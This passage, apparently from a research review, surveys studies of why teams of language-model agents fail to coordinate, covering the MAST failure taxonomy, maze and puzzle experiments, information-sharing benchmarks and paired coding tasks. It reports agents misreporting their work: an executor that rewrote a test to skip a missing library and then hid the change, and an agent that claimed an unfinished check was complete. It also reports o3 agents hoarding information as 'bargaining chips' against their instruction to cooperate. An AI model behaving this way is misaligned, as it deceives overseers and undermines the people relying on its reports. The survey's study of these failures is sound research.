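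Third, an agent may have the information and later lose it. A HyperAgent executor found that its test needed the lightgbm software library, which was missing, so it rewrote the test to avoid the library. It then told the planner that someone still had to install lightgbm, as if it had never rewritten the test. Requiring agents to pass on what they read might have prevented the phone login failure. It wouldn't have helped with the painter problem, where the right answer was already in the agent's context, or with the executor, which had lost track of its own work.

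Annotators can give different labels to events that look almost the same. In the Matplotlib run, the navigator worked out a fix but didn't mention it to the planner, and the annotators marked this as information withholding. Another HyperAgent team was fixing a bug in Pylint, a program that checks code for errors. The team's navigator wrote down the cause and a code change to fix it, but sent the planner only the bug's location and some of the existing code. The planner then set out to investigate how to fix the bug. The annotators marked this as a reasoning-action mismatch. Mismatch is about 15 times as common as withholding in the final count, so if many mismatches are like this one, agents keep useful information to themselves more often than the 0.85% figure for withholding suggests.

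Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated judge could confuse failure modes with similar symptoms. Correlations between their three broad categories are low, from 0.17 to 0.32, but correlations between individual modes reach 0.63.

Some multi-agent runs fail because the framework's software can't parse a model's output, even though another copy of the model might have understood it. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a specific format. Running on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, AgentVerse often produced no final answer because a model's output didn't match a required format. Such format errors accounted for 52.89% of its errors on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 57.44% on a set of mathematics problems.

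### Disagreement among judges

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language-model judges agree with each other. They ran 12 multi-agent systems and gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a response was broadly right or wrong, but disagreed on the type of failure. For example, when one system replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of a legislative assembly, GPT-OSS-120B classified the response as an empty prediction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact or entity.

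Ma and colleagues used their own six categories, so they weren't testing MAST's labels. But distinguishing an empty answer from a wrong one should be easier than distinguishing information withholding from a reasoning-action mismatch, which can require following several agents through thousands of lines. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, an agent repeatedly found the correct answer, but the agent responsible for revising the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. This run would be hard to place in MAST because it could count as ignored input, incorrect verification or a failure to recognize when to stop. A judge that saw only the responses might even count a run like this as a success, because they include the correct answer.

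Researchers also don't always define MAST's modes the same way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases in which a team had to settle on a probability. In one, the agents were drawn to a midpoint while trying to reach a consensus. That case fits no single mode, and the paper lists the closest match as mode 2.4, which it calls "state desynchronization". In the final version of MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding. Anyone who pools MAST counts from different papers should first check that the labels mean the same thing.

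### How far the runs test shared weights

All 18 configurations in the MAST dataset list one model each, so when two model-driven agents failed to work together, they were copies of the same model. The large exception is MathChat, the AG2 setup with mathproxyagent, in which the assistant worked with a program instead of another copy. MathChat supplied 597 of the 1,642 transcripts and the published example of agents failing to recognize when to stop. In that example, the assistant correctly said three times that a problem didn't contain enough information to solve it, and each time the program prompted it to continue.

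Even outside AG2, the judge's inter-agent label often doesn't mean that an agent misjudged its partner. Ishfaq and Melo searched 242 such transcripts for cases they could turn into test questions about what a partner knew. A transcript qualified only if the partner had an identifiable role, belief or intention, another agent failed to take it into account, and the record showed what that agent should have done. Of the 242, 39 qualified, 21 were ambiguous, 36 contained no suitable partner and 146 failed for other reasons. In a trial on 18 transcripts, the two researchers agreed on 17 (kappa = 0.92).

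The question also had to have a reasonably clear answer, so 39 is probably an undercount of the real misjudgments. Among MetaGPT runs, 28 of 53 transcripts with GPT-4o qualified, compared with none of 86 with CodeLlama. Many of the CodeLlama transcripts consisted of repeated prompts and circular exchanges, with too little sensible conversation to identify a misunderstanding. A stronger model may therefore fail less often overall while a larger share of its failures are recognizably about coordination, although Ishfaq and Melo caution that the runs weren't a controlled comparison of models.

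In one MetaGPT run with Claude, a coder scheduling a daily program put a time such as 09:30 in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester checked how the schedule behaved without first checking its format. To catch the error, the tester needed to suspect a mistake that it might easily have made itself, since it was a copy of the same model.

Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on their 39 questions to see whether it would get better at reasoning about partners. The training barely changed the weights, and the model gave the same answers on the held-out questions as before, so the experiment does not show whether developers can train this skill into a model.

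Cemri and colleagues didn't report a solo baseline for these runs, so nobody can calculate the coordination loss from their data. Some tasks were deliberately simple, such as writing Tic-Tac-Toe or Sudoku, which have many solutions online. Failures on these tasks suggest a coordination problem, because the model could probably have written such programs alone. The examples are more convincing than the overall failure rates, because they show teams that already had the right answer, or a fact they needed, and didn't use it.

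Cemri and colleagues didn't compare same-model teams with mixed ones, so their study can't show whether shared weights help. In MetaGPT, they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the whole team, so their finding that GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures compares one same-model team with another.

The transcripts support the claim that copies have no conflicting goals, but only weakly, because the tasks gave agents no reason to compete. None of the 14 failure modes describes agents with conflicting aims, and in the published examples no agent gains anything by leaving out a fact or abandoning its role. The phone agent's silence, for example, caused both it and the supervisor to fail their task.

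### Results with newer models

The models in the MAST dataset range from CodeLlama, released in 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, so the shares are weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which three newer models tried to find the causes of simulated outages in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash identified 75.5% of the causes on average, Kimi K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%. The more successful models also had fewer different failure modes per failed run, with an average of 2.6 for Gemini, 4.7 for Kimi and 5.3 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS lost its conversation history in 24% of runs and Gemini in none.

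Each of these runs had only one agent, yet they still showed failures classified as inter-agent. Reasoning-action mismatch appeared in 92% of Kimi's failed runs, 94% of GPT-OSS's runs and 31% of Gemini's. Roughly a quarter of Kimi's failed runs involved derailment, often because the agent had started debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the outage. In the MAST dataset, mismatch and derailment make up 20.6 of the roughly 32 percentage points in the inter-agent category, so almost two thirds of that category consists of failures that can occur with only one agent. The other four modes (resetting the conversation, not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input) add up to less than 12% of all failures. That is a better starting estimate of how often communication between agents broke down, although some role, stopping and verification failures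 should also be counted.

Sebin and colleagues also found step repetition in more than 90% of Kimi's successful runs. An agent diagnosing an outage often has to recheck a measurement to see whether a service has recovered. Step repetition, the most common failure in the MAST table, may therefore often be harmless, at least in this kind of work. Their article is less clear about incorrect verification, which they call the strongest predictor of failure in one place and list among the recoverable problems in another.

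In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) also used MAST on runs of their own single agent on the same set of outage problems. They describe agents that abandoned plans and repeated tool calls, and they recommend leaving such control decisions to ordinary software. Copies of the same model diverged by chance here too. In repeated runs on the same problems, Gemini 3 Flash, the most reliable model they tested, reached the correct diagnosis in every run for only 51% of the scenarios.

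Researchers disagree about whether the system or the model is to blame. Cemri and colleagues stress organization, and expect that better models alone won't remove all 14 failure modes. *TRACE*, a different taxonomy, attributes recurring failures to the agents' weak skills, such as tracking a task's state or correcting their own errors. The MAST counts support both views. Changing the model from CodeLlama to Qwen2.5-Coder within ChatDev nearly eliminated role disobedience. Changing the framework from ChatDev to MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Coder reversed the pattern of stopping failures. In both comparisons, all the agents in a team had the same weights.

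MAST may also miss failures that its seven systems had little chance to produce. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST's 14 modes for teams that adapt their own pattern of collaboration, and notes that a problem can start at one stage of a run and spread through later interactions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep private information and act for different people, whereas MAST's systems shared a workspace and a central program that directed the work. Its list includes some failures that also occur in MAST, such as delegating a task and then not using the result, and others that have no counterpart there, such as "undiscovered capability". Two copies working for different people have the same abilities but may have different tools and permissions, and neither copy can learn about the other's tools or permissions from its own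 weights.

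## Copies that each hold part of the information

The annotated transcripts had no solo baseline, so they don't show how much worse copies perform as a team than alone. Controlled experiments can measure this loss by dividing the facts of one problem between two copies and letting them talk.

### Two copies in one maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. A solo agent saw the whole map. In the paired test, two copies of a model each saw the map with about half the cells hidden, but together their maps showed every cell. The copies could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to move one step at a time and agree on each move. If the shortest route is *a* steps long and the pair's last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the pair scores (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so reaching the goal scores 1.

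About half the models solved nearly every maze alone. Davidson and colleagues also gave a single agent both incomplete maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse than with one full map. Almost every model did worse with a copy as a partner than alone, but the size of the drop varied widely. Two copies of GPT-5 had an average score of 0.99 and two copies of grok-3-mini 0.90, while two copies of the bigger grok-3 averaged 0.41. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in 1% of runs.

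In one grok-3 run, the first copy described its map in (row, column) coordinates without mentioning the order. It reported that (1,2) and (2,1) were both open, although (2,1) was hidden on its map. The other copy used (column, row), so it read "(1,2)" as the cell in row 2, column 1, which its own map showed as a wall. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mistake.

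Either order would have worked if both copies had used it. Their training had made both orders familiar but hadn't settled which one to use here, and each copy picked independently. They needed to make sure they understood the message in the same way, which linguists call grounding.

Stronger models often establish common ground at the start. OpenAI's o3 began one maze by defining a coordinate system, stating where it was and asking for the cells it couldn't see, whereas GPT-4.1-mini only explained some of the map's symbols. Across 53 pairings, Davidson and colleagues scored how thoroughly agents established common ground, for example by agreeing on the start and goal or merging their maps. These scores correlated with success (r = 0.69). Success averaged 0.75 for pairs that planned more than three moves ahead and 0.47 for those that planned step by step, but planning ahead did not help pairs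 that had established no common ground.

These are correlations, but a separate experiment, relay inference, gives better evidence. In it, o3 starts a conversation with a weaker model, and a second copy of the weaker model then takes o3's place. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weaker models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 could not have given away the route, because it had seen only its own half of the map. After the switch, the two agents had identical weights, as in the ordinary same-model test, but their contexts now contained a clear way of describing the maze. Bringing in o3 later helped less, probably because o3 tends to imitate the style of the conversation it joins.

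Solo and paired agents both read in the prompt that the game was timed and that they should hurry. This may have widened the gap, because only the pairs had to agree on a coordinate system, so rushing may have hurt them more.

### The loss across 32 tasks

*The Collaboration Tax* applies the same design to 11 models and 32 tasks. On average, two copies together scored 28% below the solo score. The loss was 44% on the 11 spatial tasks (such as mazes and street maps), 24% on the 11 relational tasks (such as questions about family trees) and 15% on the 10 constraint tasks (such as seating plans and meeting schedules).

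Part of that loss might come from having to work with two partial descriptions. To measure this, the experiment included a control in which one agent received both halves, in the same form as a pair would, and had to merge them alone.

| Tasks | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each | Share of loss due to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 85% |
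| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 86% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 80% |

The paper reports that a single agent kept 93–99% of its score when it had to merge the two halves of the information itself. Most of the loss, 80–86%, appeared only when a second copy took over one of the halves. The same model could combine the halves well within one context but often failed to across two, so sharing weights was not enough for coordination on these tasks.

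More capable models lost less of their solo score when they worked with a copy. The weakest lost about half, while GPT-5's average fell from 0.994 to 0.932 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.945 to 0.869. On the constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than one agent alone. The figures for weak models are harder to interpret. The tasks were meant to be easy for one agent, but GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.575 alone, and a model that can barely solve a maze may fail in a long conversation for reasons other than coordination.

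### Where the conversations went wrong

To find out why pairs failed, the experimenters had a language model write 700 descriptions of failed runs. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and grouped the themes into four stages of a conversation: grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation. A second automated judge then checked every same-model run for each stage. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of four human experts, with kappas from 0.51 to 0.73.

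*The Collaboration Tax* uses "grounding" more narrowly than linguists do, to mean that every claim can be traced to something one of the agents was shown. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at this on a street map whose walls only the second copy could see. The second copy announced a combined map before its partner had shared anything useful, and it swapped the rows and columns of its own walls, so that a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). The partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned their route around the wrong ones. The grok-3 copies had followed different conventions, whereas here one copy misreported its own map, which its partner couldn't see to check.

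Two copies of GPT-4o-mini each held six clues to a logic puzzle about four houses. They took turns announcing one clue and drawing a conclusion, but neither asked the other for a specific fact. The conversation lasted seven turns, too few to share all twelve clues at one per turn. They got 1 of 12 details right.

Integration means writing down what both copies' views imply together before settling on an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro never combined their maps in a maze task, and they scored 0.083. Their conversation lasted four messages. The first copy proposed a step to the right and asked what its partner could see. The partner repeated the move without answering, the first copy agreed and asked again, and the partner declared the maze complete.

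Re-derivation means that the partner works through a proposed answer before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent wrote out a merged map with a wall at (3,4), but then listed (3,4) as open while checking its route. It ended the task in the same message, so its partner, which might well have noticed the contradiction, never got a turn.

In 67% of the failed runs, at least two of the four behaviors were missing. Asking was the only one missing in 14%, more often than any other behavior. Another 13% showed all four behaviors, so the list doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

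The experimenters then added four rules to the prompt:

- Cite a source for every value or position, either your own view or a particular message from your partner.
- In your second message, ask for one specific fact.
- Before proposing an answer, write out the combined facts from both views.
- Don't end the task until the other agent has shown its own recalculation.

Together these rules recovered 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. Conversations fell from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9, although individual messages grew longer. Without the recalculation rule, the recovery fell to 10%, and without the question rule, it fell to 18%. Dropping the rule about combined facts made almost no difference, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the rules with confidence.

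The 38% is a rough figure. The average gain in the main results was 0.079 points, but in a comparison of conversation lengths over 31 tasks, scores rose only from 0.402 to 0.439. In both cases the weights stayed the same, so the copies were already able to converse better than they did by default. They needed an explicit protocol to use some of that ability.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, found that asking questions first improves agents' joint predictions when the relevant evidence depends on something only one agent knows. This was true of the copy that alone knew which of 1,024 bits it needed. The advantage can disappear if the other agent can fit everything useful into one short message, so requiring agents to ask questions won't always help. They also found that agents who report only a probability can discard essential information, and that agents may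 misuse evidence even after receiving enough of it.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) argues that agents need to recognize their own uncertainty and interpret their partner's. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), "directors" with different information instructed a "builder", and teams recovered more easily from noise in messages than from irrelevant or low-quality information.

### Whether a different partner would do better

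*The Collaboration Tax* also tested three mixed pairs that combined GPT-4.1-nano with a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.352, while two copies of a stronger model averaged between 0.802 and 0.932. The mixed pairs scored from 0.706 to 0.756, depending on the models and on which one spoke first. These scores were above the midpoint between the two same-model scores, but always below the score for two copies of the stronger model.

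These results say very little about shared weights, because the partners differed so much in ability.

The mixed pairs asked each other more questions than same-model pairs on the spatial and relational tasks. The paper suggests that differences between partners prompt questions that two copies would skip. If that is right, similarity can be a disadvantage, because an agent may assume that a partner so like itself needs no explanation. But strong models may simply ask more questions, and every mixed pair contained a strong model, while some same-model pairs were copies of weak ones. With only three mixed pairings, all using the same weak partner, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

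A fairer test pairs models of similar strength. Davidson and colleagues ran several such pairs in their mazes, with mixed results.

| First speaker | Second speaker | Mixed pair | Two copies of the first | Two copies of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | grok-3 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
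| grok-3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| grok-4 | grok-3-mini | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Who spoke first mattered at least as much as whether the two models had the same weights. When GPT-4.1-mini opened a conversation with grok-3, the pair did much worse than either model did with its own copy, which suggests that similarity helped. But the pair scored 0.42 when grok-3 spoke first.

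Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do better with other models than with itself. Part of this difference came from the scoring software, which couldn't follow the copies when they sometimes split up and explored the maze separately. In other runs, the model kept seeking agreement on the last move instead of proposing the next one. Two agents with that habit could stall indefinitely, while a different partner might propose the next move.

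After adjusting for the strength and family of the models, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower in same-model pairs than in mixed ones. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely as other pairs to disagree about strategy or coordinates. Less disagreement isn't always an advantage, because a partner that objects to a wrong move can keep the run from failing. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, but grok-3-mini defended it and went back over the map with Gemini until Gemini recognized the mistake.

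### Teams of up to 100 copies

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 computing tasks to teams of 2 to 100 copies. Each copy held an equal share of the data, had no assigned role, and had to submit the complete answer. All the copies acted at once in each round and saw the others' messages in the next. On average, 37% of DeepSeek-V3.1 copies submitted the right answer, compared with 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

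The tasks fall into three levels. In the first, one agent can collect a short partial result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number. In the second, agents mainly need data from their neighbors, as when computing running totals. In the third, any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting a list. Each cell of the table gives GPT-OSS-120B's success rate for a single agent with all the data, then for the team.

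| Copies | Collecting results | Exchanging with neighbors | Exchanging with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% / 82% | 90% / 62% | 80% / 41% |
| 10 | 77% / 51% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 9% |
| 50 | 33% / 18% | 30% / 6% | 27% / 0% |
| 100 | 20% / 10% | 13% / 5% | 10% / 0% |

The solo scores also fall, because the amount of data grows with team size. Large amounts of data are the main reason to use a team, yet the team did worse than the single agent at every size. The comparison is somewhat harsh on teams because every member had to end up with the full answer, while a real team often needs only one member to have it.

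The copies did organize themselves to some extent. When 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0, which became the collector although nobody had appointed it. When they had to compute running totals, they mostly wrote to their neighbors. This is some of the best evidence that copies can form a sensible structure without instructions, but the prompts hinted at the task's structure, and the agents' numbers gave them the kind of label that identical agents need to break a tie. On the hardest tasks, a self-appointed leader made results worse because it couldn't handle all the data it received.

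Liu and colleagues classified the failures in about 300 runs, some of which had more than one failure. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer too early. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others and gave 208 instead of 114. In 90 runs, the agents did not agree on an answer. One team of 100 produced 12 different answers to a checksum problem, with 86 agents choosing the same number. In 86 runs, agents had received all the data, according to the logs, but still calculated wrongly, sometimes by as little as 1 (619 instead of 620).

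Liu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is combining the information agents receive, not communication. The calculation errors support this, but premature answers are partly a communication failure, since an agent that stops at 28 partners lacks most of the data. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents also sent fewer messages to each teammate as teams grew, from an average of 2.8 in teams of two to 0.14 in teams of 100.

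### Facts that nobody thinks to ask for

In the mazes, each copy could see that part of its map was missing, but agents often can't tell that they lack information. Psychologists study this situation in people with a test called a hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows some facts that favor a wrong option, and each member also holds private facts that point to the right one when the group combines them. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which *Consilience* (2026) summarizes, found that people talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one person knows.

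In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks in which each language model agent holds part of the information. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. None of these private facts is decisive alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right answer.

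Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each held part of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. This coordination loss of about 50 percentage points is far larger than the average loss in the two-agent puzzles. Larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

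People also struggle with these tasks, but less than the copies do. On three of the tasks, people chose correctly 60% of the time when they had all the facts, and groups with divided facts chose correctly 39% of the time after discussion. GPT-4.1 agents scored 73% with all the facts and 23% with divided facts. Dividing the facts left the human groups with about two thirds of their full-information accuracy and the copies with about a third, although the people in each group, unlike the copies, differed from one another.

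The agents could use a private fact once one of them had mentioned it, but before that happened they usually settled on what they all knew. Nobody had told them that their information differed. This made the test demanding, but it is realistic for agents that have each read different files. Under these conditions, a copy that predicts what its partner knows by imagining itself in the partner's place will be wrong if it assumes that they have both read the same text.

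A simple communication protocol substantially improved the groups' accuracy in several model families. Newer experiments also suggest that deliberately dividing information need not be harmful. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gave forecasting agents a common pool of evidence and different private evidence. Its method improved the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by at least 13% over the strongest single-agent or multi-agent alternative in the comparison. Agents that had all read the same evidence tended to follow each other, and giving them different evidence made their mistakes less alike.

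Pooling information works less well when an agent can't be trusted. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested three systems of same-model agents that together had enough evidence to recover the facts. The agents could combine their evidence, but misinformation from one key agent disrupted the process.

### Copies that don't help when helping is free

All the agents above were apparently trying to solve the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents would try to help each other. Ten copies of a model worked in a simulated company with 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept it. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximize the revenue of the whole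 system. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and immediately submits finished tasks completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, which tests their willingness to help. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask and submit, which tests their competence. The table gives the number of tasks completed as a share of the number the simple program completes. The last column gives the share of the agents' private notes that contained words about withholding, bargaining or putting themselves first.

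| Model | Normal | Automated requests | Automated answers | Notes about withholding or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
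| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

The o3 agents were able to do the work, but they treated information as something to trade. One wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could keep what it needed, even though it would still have any piece it sent. Unlike the phone agent that left out the username format, the o3 agents seem to have believed that withholding information would benefit them.

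This is direct evidence against the claim that copies have no conflicting goals. The agents had the same weights and the same instruction, and some still put their own tasks first. The evidence against the claim was much weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, whose notes contained no such language, so whether copies have conflicting goals evidently depends on the model.

The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weak, although Yadav and colleagues also count it among the models that do. It answered 95% of requests in the normal runs, and almost none of its notes mentioned bargaining. Its output fell by two thirds only when software requested every missing piece in every round, so the drop may have been due to the volume of requests rather than unwillingness to share.

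The setting may have encouraged rivalry, because each agent saw a board with every agent's individual revenue, and sending information never raised the sender's own figure. Hiding the board, along with some other information, raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% and o3's by 22%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Adding three plain instructions (request what you need, send what others request, submit as soon as you can) raised GPT-5-mini's output by 99% and o3's by 83%.

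What worked best for o3 was a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information an agent shared. With it, the number of tasks that o3 teams completed rose from 34 to 100, still less than half of the maximum. A firm staffed by these o3 agents would have needed to pay them to answer their colleagues' questions, whereas Dai and Patel expected firms of AI copies to avoid the costs of monitoring and incentives.

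### Evidence from late 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models can do better without being told how to cooperate. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave agents a message board that they were free to ignore. Models that performed better alone also tended to post more. Among the frontier models from OpenAI and Google, only Argon, Sol and Astra made large gains from posting. Several others posted messages but gained little or nothing. Access to a message board may therefore be enough for the best current models to communicate usefully.

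Researchers are also moving from puzzles to work that resembles real jobs. *TeamGym* (2026) uses cases from law, finance, medicine and software engineering, and compares one agent that has all the relevant facts with a team whose members each have some of them. In a third condition, the team members receive source documents and have to find their facts first. This separates failing to pass on a fact from never noticing it, which look the same from outside.

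Teams can also beat single agents by a wide margin when the task rewards exploration. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) had agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. On the four games that teams of five solved at least once, communication raised the average solve rate from 13.8% to 50%. A single agent failed one of these games in all 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. Matching the final solve rate of a team of five would have taken about 6.6 times as many agents working separately.

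In that comparison, each team member had as large a budget as an agent working alone. When five agents shared one agent's budget, they did worse than a single agent.

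## Copies working on one codebase

Software is a harder test than the puzzles because two agents can each write good code and still produce a program that doesn't work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Both agents in a pair ran the same model.

### Two features, two workspaces

Each task adds two features to a project, and each agent reads the description of only one. The features are small, changing 52 lines of code on average, and Khatua and colleagues checked that one program could contain both. But the features usually affect the same code, and their reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks.

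Each agent edits its own copy of the project and can't see its partner's. It can send messages, which reach the partner before the partner's next step. When both agents have finished, software merges their edits. If the agents changed the same part of a file in different ways, there is a merge conflict. The software can then try keeping both versions, or use a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features.

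| Model | Solo | Two copies | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two best models succeeded about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half their solo rate. They put the average loss at 30% in the abstract and at 41% in an appendix that weights every difficulty level equally. The raw counts for all five models imply 46%. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on the hardest tasks because even solo agents rarely succeeded at them.

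Two people can split a task without failing as often as the agents did. In the version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while the agents solved 3 out of 10 under the same constraints. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone, so lack of coding ability doesn't explain the gap.

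On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average, since the best pairs succeeded on only 28% of the full set. If each extra agent added a feature that had to work, some decline was inevitable. But if each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, the rate at which all succeeded would fall from 69% with two agents to 57% with three and 47% with four, a smaller decline than the one observed.

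### Agreeing where to edit, but not what to build

Taking away the message tool made almost no difference to the pass rate. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% of tasks with or without it, and the average across the five models was 17.1% with it and 17.6% without. Yet the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts. When either agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% when neither did. Agents also referred to line numbers more often in conflict-free runs, an average of 32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. Both comparisons are correlations, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of runs in which agents plan early.

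Fewer conflicts didn't lead to more successes, partly because software could repair many of the conflicts anyway. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks if they could send messages and 13.9% if they couldn't. When the software could keep both versions of conflicting lines, they passed 26.6% with messages and 26.7% without.

A clean merge doesn't guarantee a working program. Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). Their agents were much better at spatial coordination.

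One pair had to extend a function in Jinja, a program for filling in templates. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option controlling whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and agent 2 an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same short definition at the top of the function, so the agents had to coordinate.

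The two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit what. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 included both options in its patch. It then reported that case sensitivity was on by default, when it should have been off. Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should match Jinja's existing sort function, but neither agent noticed the contradiction. One sentence stating the default and asking the partner to use it would have been enough to prevent the error.

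The prompt probably encouraged this preoccupation with line numbers. It included instructions that the agents "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should divide files into separate ranges of lines, but no instruction to agree on defaults, names or behavior. Khatua and colleagues had added these instructions one by one to fix problems in earlier runs, and they report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains. They don't describe a version that put the same emphasis on what to build.

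### Why the pairs failed

To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed transcripts by hand and assigned the failures to three groups.

In the largest group of failures, 42%, one agent has wrong expectations about its partner. The partner has clearly explained what it is doing, but the agent carries on as if that work weren't happening. In one run, agent A said it would edit a file and call a function that agent B was writing, and B said exactly where it would insert its code. A then worked as if B's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

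Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the study, describes two agents adding new data types to the same file. Agent A began a message "WAIT Agent B!" and warned that adding A's type as well as B's own would cause a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's type. B's version of A's type left out the curly braces that the format required, and the merged program kept that version, so A's tests failed.

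These failures are some evidence against the idea that copies coordinate by predicting one another. A had told B what A was writing and what would go wrong, so B didn't have to predict anything, but B still didn't change its plan.

Broken commitments account for 32% of the failures. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported the work as complete, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the other agent's files.

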